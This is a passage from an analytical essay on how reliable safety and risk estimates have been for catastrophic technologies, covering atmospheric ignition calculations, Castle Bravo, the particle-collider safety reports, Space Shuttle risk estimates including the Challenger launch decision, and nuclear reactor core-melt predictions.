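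In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction with an accelerator built for the purpose. Alexander Zucker, who worked on the experiments, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less likely than Teller's team had assumed. The team had meant their 1946 report to err on the side of overestimating that likelihood, so the correction strengthened its conclusion.

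The timing of the first test is harder to defend, because it took place in July 1945, before the report or the measurements existed. Even the report called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, since the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing that hydrogen bombs were safe, so he had a reason to stress the contrast.

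Wiescher and Langanke point out that the report also left out a reaction in which neutrons from the explosion turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon. This reaction did happen, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of radioactive carbon in the air. It could not ignite the atmosphere, but the omission shows that experts working carefully through a list of reactions can miss one.

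Nobody outside the project checked the wartime calculations. Richard Fisher's *The moments that could have accidentally ended humanity* quotes Ord as finding no evidence that any elected representative knew of the risk. James Conant, the president of Harvard, watched the first explosion and briefly believed the world was ending, because the flash was longer and brighter than he had expected.

### Castle Bravo

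The Castle Bravo bomb, which exploded in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, used lithium as its main fuel. Its designers expected one form of the element, lithium-6, to contribute to the explosion and another, lithium-7, to remain inert. They removed much of the lithium-7, but fast neutrons broke up what remained, producing tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

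The bomb yielded 15 megatons (million tonnes of TNT). Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons in one work and 6 in another, while Ord and colleagues give a range of 4 to 8. The explosion was therefore about two to four times as powerful as predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Ord notes that by 1954 American scientists knew more about fusion than they had during the war and had spent much longer on the Bravo calculation, yet they still made a serious mistake. He thinks we should demand less than a 1% chance of a major error in the calculation when the risk is to all of humanity, and Bravo makes him doubt that the wartime work met that standard. He suggests that a separate team could have analysed the problem from scratch while a "red team" looked for the strongest arguments against testing.

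### One right and one wrong

Ord writes in *The Precipice* that of two major thermonuclear calculations, the scientists "got one right and one wrong". He warns that this does not mean the risk of igniting the atmosphere was as high as 50%, but says the record was not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on. Fisher quotes the passage as a comment on Castle Bravo, but it describes both calculations as made "that summer", which fits the 1942 meeting better than a test in March 1954. The 1942 group also made a mistake about fusion. Bethe told Scientific American that they thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which later proved very difficult. Whichever mistake is counted, the record is one error in two calculations.

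One error in two calculations is very weak evidence about the error rate. If every such calculation has the same chance p of being wrong, a standard 95% interval for p runs from about 1.3% to 98.7%. At the lower end, the chance of at least one error in two is 2.5%, so 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.025. At the upper end, the chance that at least one of the two is right is 2.5%, so 1 − p² = 0.025.

Even this wide interval is valid only if the two cases are a fair sample. Bravo is famous because the prediction failed, and the comparison leaves out successful predictions for other hydrogen bombs. A researcher could get a much better estimate by comparing the predicted and actual yields of every thermonuclear test.

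The two calculations also had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, so they had no reason to exaggerate it. The 1946 report was meant to establish a worst case, and it could contain large errors and still reach the right conclusion. An error of a factor of three would not have affected Bethe's argument from the stars. At the highest temperatures in the 1946 report, where the safety factor was only 1.6, the same error could have reversed the balance, although no bomb could have heated enough air to matter.

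Worst-case assumptions help when a scientist knows about a reaction but not how strong it is. But Bravo's designers treated a reaction as absent, and worst-case assumptions about the other reactions would not have corrected that mistake.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues developed their formula for exactly this problem:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

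The total probability of a catastrophe X is the chance that it occurs and the safety argument A is sound, plus the chance that it occurs and A is flawed. In the paper's example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw turns a reported risk of one in a billion into about one in a million. Making the reported figure a thousand times smaller would hardly change that total, so checking the argument would be a better way to lower it.

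Doubts of this size change the estimate substantially only when the reported risk is tiny. If the reported risk had been 10%, the same chance of a flaw would leave the total at almost exactly 10%. Even when the reported risk is tiny, the adjustment is worth making only if the stakes are very high. An extra one-in-a-million chance of disaster is worth investigating if the disaster would kill a billion people, but not if it would be a house fire.

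Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument can overstate a risk as well as understate it. But they point out that when the reported risk is one in a billion, nearly any other value would be higher, so doubts about the argument should raise the estimate. If a disaster is reported as almost certain, such doubts should lower the estimate.

Another worry is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so not dropping it seems equally dangerous and the two risks cancel out. This answer is convincing for pencils but less helpful for a new kind of experiment, where people may disagree about whether a proposed mechanism is plausible.

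They acknowledge that their own argument might also be flawed. But even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in their example would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the figure in the report.

### Compton's limit and Bethe's denial

The formula helps explain the disagreement between Compton, who reportedly set a limit of three in a million, and Bethe, who called ignition impossible. AI Impacts notes that Compton lived three years after Pearl Buck published her account in 1959 and never disputed it, so he probably did accept such a limit.

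Bethe seems to be right about the physics. The 1946 report compares energy gains with energy losses, which doesn't produce a probability such as three in a million. But "impossible" describes only the risk if the argument is sound, so it sets P(X | A) to zero. The total risk is then P(X | not A) × P(not A), which is zero only if the argument cannot be wrong or if the catastrophe could not happen even if it were.

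Compton's figure makes more sense as a limit on this remaining risk. If the argument had a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance of ignition given a flaw would have to be below 0.3% to stay within the limit. If the chance of a flaw were 1%, the most Ord would allow, the chance of ignition given a flaw would have to be below 0.03%. Bethe's comparison with the stars gives some reason to think the chance was that low, since the comparison relied on observation as well as theory. There is no record of anyone making this calculation before the test.

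Whether three in a million was a reasonable limit is a separate question. AI Impacts calculates that a risk that size amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, and to at least 30 million if people not yet born also count. Compton told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity, but Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test.

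### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide a scientific argument into three parts. The theory is the background science, such as the law of gravity. The model applies the theory to a particular case. A model for predicting an asteroid's path, for example, includes some planets and leaves out others. The calculation derives a result from the model. A theory or model only has to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's physics is adequate for many purposes, though not exactly true.

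Theories, models and calculations have each failed in practice. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produced extra heat. Ord and colleagues call this a failure of theory. They class Bravo as a failure of the model because its designers understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction. A calculation error destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

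An argument is sound only if all three parts hold. With T, M and C standing for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, the probability is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

If these probabilities were, say, 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the chance of at least one failure would be about 1.6%. The formula assumes that calculation errors are equally likely whatever the model. That is doubtful, because a more detailed model usually needs more calculations, which means more chances for error.

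The division also shows why the usual margin of error is not enough. Scientists can vary the numbers in a model, such as the strength of each reaction, to see how much each one affects the result. But this would not have alerted Bravo's designers to the role of lithium-7, because their model contained no number for it.

Safety plans can also fail because people do not follow them. Before the Apollo 11 Moon landing in 1969, NASA planned to keep the returning astronauts inside their capsule until they reached quarantine, in case they brought back dangerous microbes. According to Fisher, officials then decided to open the hatch at sea because the capsule would be hot and uncomfortable. Opening it let the air inside escape, so any risk estimate that assumed a sealed capsule no longer applied. The Moon had no microbes, so the change did no harm.

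### How often scientific work contains errors

There are no reliable statistics on how often risk assessments contain calculation errors, so Ord and colleagues use figures from other kinds of work.

| Evidence | Error rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted biomedical papers | 0.0063% raw, 0.1–1% modelled | Papers that journals withdrew |
| Hospital drug doses | 1–2% | Wrong doses given to patients |
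| Statistics in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% | Flawed individual results |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | About 88% | Spreadsheets containing errors |

The raw retraction rate of 0.0063% comes from a study of MEDLINE, a database covering more than 5,000 biomedical journals. The study estimated that the rate would rise to between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. But the range includes fraud, which they set aside. They cite a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to honest mistakes. Applying that share to the range gives about 0.06–0.6%, so the lower end is below their estimate of one in a thousand (0.1%).

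Retractions are the closest match to a safety argument in that they concern whole papers whose conclusions other scientists no longer trust. They are otherwise a poor match, since biomedical papers often depend on samples of patients or animals, while a collider report depends on theoretical physics. Ord and colleagues accept that the physical sciences may be less prone to error.

The dosing figure measures errors in much simpler work. Across several studies, a median of about 5% of drug administrations involved an error, and 15–40% of those errors concerned the dose. Hospital staff have strong reasons to get doses right, but they work quickly and can't spend weeks checking each one. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts do better, though not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations. This rate is a guess informed by the hospital data, and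 it applies to each calculation rather than to a whole report.

The last two rows of the table probably overstate the danger. Most of the mistakes in published statistics came from rounding or copying, and few such slips would turn a safe experiment into a dangerous one. The same is true of many spreadsheet errors. A small mistake can still matter if it stays hidden until conditions become extreme. A bug in a standard Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in very long lists.

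All of these figures date from 2008 or earlier. Newer retraction figures would be hard to compare with them, because retractions can rise when journals become more willing to withdraw papers, even if scientists' error rate stays the same. A more useful study would select safety assessments at random, have independent experts repeat them, and record how often an error changed the conclusion.

### The collider safety reports

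Particle colliders provide a small but direct record of safety arguments. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in 2000, the main fear was that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more strangelets. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to assess this and other dangers. The committee thought theory alone ruled out a disaster, but it also pointed out that the Moon has survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays. According to AI Impacts, this evidence limited the risk to between one in 100,000 and two in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions.

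The Moon is an imperfect comparison because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through it, while two beams that collide head-on in a machine could leave one almost at rest. Arnon Dar's team therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any resulting strangelets, and some would end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. From the observed rate of stellar explosions, the team calculated that the risk was less than two in a billion for each year the collider ran. The team divided one by that figure to claim that the collider would be safe for 500 million years.

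Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the team's argument. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, roughly 1.5 million times the stated yearly limit of two in a billion. At the one-in-a-thousand rate they suggest for simple calculations, it would be about 3%. These are chances of a flaw in the argument, not of a disaster, but the possibility of a flaw means the limit can't be taken as the total risk.

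In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers can exist only on planets that have survived. They corrected for this with a model of when planets formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would probably live on old planets where life happened to arise early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which strengthened the original conclusion, but the collider had already been running for five years. Ord and colleagues add that the correction depends on the planetary model and on the reasoning about observers, either of which could be wrong.

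The arguments about black holes also changed, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson describes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*.

| Year | Safety argument | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole | In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, under certain assumptions |
| 1999 | The rate of stellar explosions limits the risk from strangelets | In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom found and corrected a flaw |
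| 2003 | Any black hole would quickly evaporate | A leading expert questioned the theory in 2004, and CERN stopped relying on it |
| 2008 | Several arguments together rule out dangerous black holes | The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed this, and the authors answered some of his points |

Physicists found flaws in two of these four arguments, and CERN stopped using a third. That is far above the modelled retraction rate of 0.1–1%, but four arguments are too few to give a reliable error rate, especially since they concern related questions and three are about the same hazard. They also received unusual attention because the public was worried. Still, they are more relevant than biomedical papers or drug charts because they are actual safety arguments for high-stakes experiments.

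Johnson suspects that the experts were looking for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached. All five members of the group CERN appointed in 2007 worked in its theory division. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on one of the safety reports, said in 2010 that the reviews were a "foregone conclusion", although he accepted that the public was entitled to a demonstration. He was confident because he thought the cosmic-ray argument answered every new worry. It may well do so, but a reviewer who is certain of the answer has less reason to search for flaws.

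### Adrian Kent's objections

Dar's team called its result "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent asked who had decided it was safe. Over ten years the bound amounts to two in 100 million, or 120 expected deaths in a world population of six billion. Kent argued that nobody would allow the collider to run if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, for instance through radiation. He also found mistakes in the probabilities stated in different versions of the reports. Ord and colleagues observe that even if these were only typing errors, they show that published risk estimates can be wrong.

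The team had shown that the expected number of deaths was at most 120, and there were theoretical reasons to think it was far lower. But the team had called the upper limit itself safe, and Kent's comparison shows that this claim needed an argument. The Brookhaven committee's limit, at its least favourable, would allow 60,000 expected deaths. The committee first called its limits a comfortable margin, but in the final version of its paper it declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

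Kent proposed a standard based on the limits regulators already set for radiation. He thought the risk of extinction should be below one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year if only people now alive count, and below 10⁻²² per year if future generations count too. He also wanted these limits agreed before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

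Stricter limits are harder for any calculation to meet. If a safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, even Kent's less demanding standard requires the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below one in a trillion. Physicists could hardly show that without another argument, which could also be flawed. Taken literally, his standard might rule out any experiment that someone has plausibly suggested could destroy the world. Compton's limit is three billion times higher, though it applied to a single decision rather than to each year, as Kent's does.

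### Whether a second argument can fill the gap

The weakest input in these calculations is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody knows this chance, but argue that we can still ask how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume a value that low without a substantial argument, and conclude that the safety report of the time should not have been the final word on the collider's safety.

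This moves the burden of proof to the physicists, but it doesn't show that the true probability is above 0.15%. For the collider to destroy the Earth, black holes would have to form, fail to evaporate, stay inside the planet and grow quickly. If physicists were wrong about one of these steps, the arguments against the others would still stand. A physicist could reasonably put the combined chance far below 0.15%, though that estimate would depend on the same theories as the safety argument.

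Another objection is that the gap can never close, because every new argument might also be wrong. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can make it much smaller, and they praise Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's 2008 study of black holes for combining several. Giddings and Mangano argue that black holes would evaporate. If they did not, physics suggests they would keep their electric charge, so those produced by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or other bodies and done visible damage long ago. If they somehow lost their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

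If each of these three arguments had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a million. But if there were also a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that undermined all of them, such as a misunderstanding of gravity, the chance that all three failed would be about one in a thousand. Adding more arguments with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

The collider's construction shows how little repeated checking may add. In 2007 one of its magnets failed violently in a test because the designers had overlooked a simple imbalance of forces. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnet, said that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed the problem. If each review had independently had a 10% chance of missing it, the chance of all four missing it would have been 1 in 10,000. The reviewers more likely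 shared an assumption or looked at the same things.

Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other scientists repeat the calculations and approach the problem with different theories and models, and that a red team try to prove the experiment dangerous. They think these methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but offer no data on how much each one helps.

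They also recommend testing a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents when the same method predicts them. The ignition and collider arguments cannot be tested this way, because they concern a single disaster that either ends the world or does not happen. Safety calculations for reactors and rockets predict accidents that people survive, so the accident record can show how wrong the predictions were.

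## Accident and near-miss records from reactors, spaceflight and nuclear forces

NASA launched the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Two of those flights killed everyone aboard, a rate of one loss in about 67 flights. *Challenger* broke apart after launch in 1986, and *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003. Several people had estimated the risk beforehand, so we can compare their predictions with the record.

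### What NASA expected

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

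The chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights is 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate. Two losses are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 per flight. The record therefore rules out the managers' figure but is consistent with both 1 in 100 and 1 in 50.

Better evidence was available before the accident. A range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Some of those were early flights, which expose design errors that engineers then fix, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket. He thought great care might bring it just below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success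 was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

NASA had also paid for a study that used such data. Jones explains in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the agency had to assess launch risks because the shuttle would carry Galileo, a space probe containing plutonium. The study found that boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. An Air Force review found no quantitative justification for those numbers and suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's internal analysis then put the probability of booster failure, which later destroyed *Challenger*, at 1 in 100,000.

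NASA may never have had a single official estimate. Bryan O'Connor, then its director of shuttle operations, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* that the figure before the accident was 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, the chance of two or more losses is only about 1 in 11,000.

The flight record is less informative about individual parts of the shuttle. Feynman found these estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

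| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough calculation. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the failures in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess works out to at least one surprise per 500 missions for each engine. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle, but 135 flights without such a loss only put a 95% upper bound of about 2% on the chance of losing a shuttle this way on any one flight, which is compatible with all the estimates in the table.

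### Estimates made with hindsight

Decades later, NASA analysts recalculated how risky the shuttle had been at each stage by applying a late risk model to the designs flown at the time (Hamlin 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed its main causes. It fell sharply only after events such as the two accidents had revealed those causes.

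*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the resulting risk estimate for the first shuttle flight as 1 in 12. Newspaper coverage of the NASA study, which Pearlman (2011) posted on a space history forum under the title *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, gave slightly higher figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. By the end of the programme the risk was about 1 in 90.

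If the newspaper's figures are right, NASA should have expected 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and it had one. The chance of one or fewer losses was about 25%, so the figures are plausible, though they imply that NASA was somewhat lucky.

Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what was learned from the two accidents, to see what a careful analyst could have predicted. Just before *Challenger*, a thorough assessment would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true level. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of roughly 10,000. Most of their error therefore came from ignoring evidence that they had or could have gathered, and only a small part from dangers that were hard to foresee.

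These "true" risks come from a model, and people who know that a seal failure destroyed one shuttle and a piece of foam another will naturally assign high probabilities to both causes. The shuttle programme manager, John Shannon, was too generous to NASA when he said there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. A longer version of the paper by Benjamin and colleagues lists a 1983 estimate of about 1 in 35 by an outside consultant, R. K. Weatherwax, who relied more on failure data than an earlier study had.

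Other rockets also failed more often in their early launches. Across 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have removed many of its faults. A rocket's long-run failure rate therefore usually understates the risk of its first flight.

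Benjamin and colleagues suggest correcting for this by adding a margin for dangers that analysts missed or underrated. The margin is about equal to the calculated risk for a cautious project that uses familiar technology. It rises to four times that risk for new technology under pressure like that on the shuttle programme, and up to nine times under extreme time pressure. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* gives NASA's current limit as a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. If a new spacecraft's calculated risk just met that limit, adding four times that risk would bring the total to 1 in 54. The multipliers come from a handful of programmes whose results were already known, so they are better as a warning than as a precise correction.

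### Apollo's abandoned forecast

Some of NASA's forecasts were pessimistic. Early in the Apollo programme, a team under Joseph Shea calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely from the Moon. A separate assessment put the chance of success below 5%. According to Jones, NASA's administrator feared that the numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the analysis. A NASA overview by Boyer (2018) reports that the agency thought the estimated risk was too high and abandoned quantitative assessment until after *Challenger*.

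Three Apollo astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967, but nobody died in space, and six of the seven attempted landings succeeded. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, as forecast, the probability of at least six successes in seven would have been about one in ten million. Either the forecast was badly wrong or NASA reduced the risk afterwards.

Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, favours the second explanation. He argues that fear of disaster made Apollo's engineers obsessively careful, and that managers then mistook the programme's success for proof that risk calculations were too pessimistic. They then approved a shuttle that sat beside its fuel tank instead of above it and gave the crew no means of escape. His account is plausible, but he also describes strong pressure to cut costs, which might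 have led to the same design even if NASA had kept its risk analysts.

A warning is hard to judge for accuracy if people act on it. If engineers made the spacecraft safer in response to the Apollo forecast, the forecast may have been right at the time even though it didn't come true. The forecast also didn't protect the crew from every danger. Shea recalled dismissing the possibility of a capsule fire before one killed three astronauts.

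### The *Challenger* launch

The shuttle's boosters were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. On several flights hot gas eroded the rings, which the designers had never intended. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's official accident report, says that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

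Officials justified accepting the erosion by claiming a safety factor of three, because the erosion on one flight had reached a third of a ring's radius and a ring in a test had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. An engineer would call that a failed design, because the load should not have caused any crack. Nobody understood why erosion varied between flights, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

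*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) draws on radio interviews with the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly and a colleague to describe the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly had warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed and recommended a delay. On a conference call, NASA's George Hardy said the advice appalled him, and Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

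Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any previous launch. Thiokol's Allan McDonald admitted that the temperature data were inconclusive, in testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. But he said that the data suggested that cold made launching more dangerous, and that the forecast was far outside the company's experience. NASA asked for more evidence that the cold was dangerous, rather than for evidence that it was safe.

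The number of errors counted in the Challenger launch decision depends on whose account is used. The Rogers Commission concluded in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that the decision was flawed because the officials who made it did not know about the engineers' written recommendation or their continuing opposition. The Commission thought they would almost certainly have waited if they had known. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, found that the managers had followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable. Each flight that returned with damaged seals made the damage seem more normal, a process she called the "normalization of deviance".

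The Commission's account describes one bad decision in 25 launches, made on one evening. Vaughan argues that NASA made the same misjudgement every time it cleared another flight without fixing the seals, and that most of those errors had no visible consequence. Her description seems closer to the evidence on the O-rings, but it makes the error rate harder to calculate because each approval relied on the one before.

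Judging whether managers were wrong to ignore a warning also requires knowing how often similar warnings preceded successes. If engineers had opposed ten earlier launches that all went well, managers would have had some reason to discount their advice, but nobody seems to have counted such objections. Studies of disasters don't supply the number, because they leave out organisations that avoided one. For example, Knief (2016), in *Man-Made Catastrophes and Lessons for Risk-Based Decision Making*, finds eleven organisational traits, such as discouraging dissent, all at least partly present at *Challenger*, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Bhopal, but doesn't cover organisations without a disaster.

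### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

Reactor accidents are too rare for an operator to learn its plant's risk from them. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of individual parts. NASA describes it as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the initiating event is a storm that cuts off a reactor's outside electricity once every 20 years. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel stays hot and needs pumps to cool it. The analyst's event tree then branches on whether each safeguard works. The core melts only if both backup generators fail and nobody restores power in time.

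To find the chance that both generators fail, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes. If each generator independently fails one time in 50, both fail together one time in 2,500. A flood or a maintenance mistake might also disable both at once, say one time in 1,000. The chance of losing both is then about 0.14%. If workers fail to restore power in time on one occasion in ten, the frequency of this sequence is

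0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.000007 per year,

or about once in 143,000 years. Repeating the process for every other sequence and adding the results gives the core-damage frequency, which is the predicted number of core melts per reactor-year. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

Most of the risk in this example comes from the shared cause. An analyst who overlooked it would report one melt in 500,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami acted like the invented flood and knocked out the backup power of several reactors at once. The method also can't include events that nobody has thought of, and the model behind the Castle Bravo bomb test had the same weakness.

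### Predicted and observed core melts

The first full assessment of this kind, the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues compare this with three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. The observed rate is one in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the prediction.

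That multiple depends on how we count. The three accidents include Fukushima as one, although three reactors melted there, and exclude smaller partial melts at the Fermi 1 plant near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

| What counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three major accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Each Fukushima reactor separately | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
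| Major accidents plus three partial melts | 6 | 15,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Early period only (Three Mile Island and Chernobyl) | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Only accidents from a known kind of risk (Fukushima) | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

Counting Fukushima as three accidents makes sense for estimating how many reactors will be destroyed, but less sense for an error rate, because one underestimate of the tsunami endangered all three reactors. If we count accidents by site, we should count years by site too. With an average of two reactors per site, 15,000 reactor-years would be 7,500 site-years, and three accidents would give a rate of 1 per 2,500 site-years. The common figure of 1 in 5,000 divides accidents counted by site by years counted by reactor.

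In the last row of the table, Benjamin and colleagues partly defend the 1975 study, arguing that it made reasonably good predictions of the risks it covered. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments misled the operators in a way the study had not included. At Chernobyl, operators took actions beyond the scope of such analyses. However, a town beside a reactor is exposed to every kind of accident, so an assessment that covers only some kinds understates the town's risk.

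The evidence against the prediction is also fairly weak. If cores melted once every 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.75 melts in 15,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. The study concerned American reactors, but only one of the three accidents was American, and Chernobyl's design was very different. The prediction looks optimistic, but unlike the shuttle managers' estimate, it is not absurd.

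Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How Safe Is Nuclear Power?*, estimated a somewhat higher rate of one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no full list of nuclear accidents, so they used lists compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool.

### Whether old accidents exaggerate today's risk

Defenders of nuclear power can reasonably reply that a pooled average treats a reactor from 1970 the same as a modern one. After Three Mile Island, engineers redesigned control rooms, and such changes help prevent many kinds of accidents. If the risk has fallen, the average is too high for today's plants.

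There is some evidence that the rate of major reactor accidents has fallen. Two of the three accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years and only one in the next 11,000. The world has roughly 400 reactors, so nearly 5,000 more reactor-years have passed without another core melt in the twelve years since Benjamin and colleagues wrote. Including them lowers the overall rate to about one accident per 6,600 reactor-years.

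Statistical studies disagree about how much the nuclear industry has learned from experience. Rose and Sweeting found little or no improvement, depending on which list of accidents they used. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) studied a larger set of incidents and accidents in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* and found that those costing more than $20 million had become less frequent, especially after Chernobyl. The rate settled at around 0.003 per reactor-year, or about one event a year worldwide. But Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Both studies could be correct, since an industry may get better at preventing common accidents without reducing the rare ones that do most of the damage. With only three major accidents, it is hard to tell whether safety has improved or the industry has been lucky.

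Designers of new reactors often calculate core-damage frequencies much lower than one in 20,000. Their plants may well be safer, but the designers use the same kind of analysis that appears to have been too optimistic before. For an entirely new technology, the early record of reactors and rockets is the more relevant comparison, and both failed more often in their early years.

### Close calls with nuclear weapons

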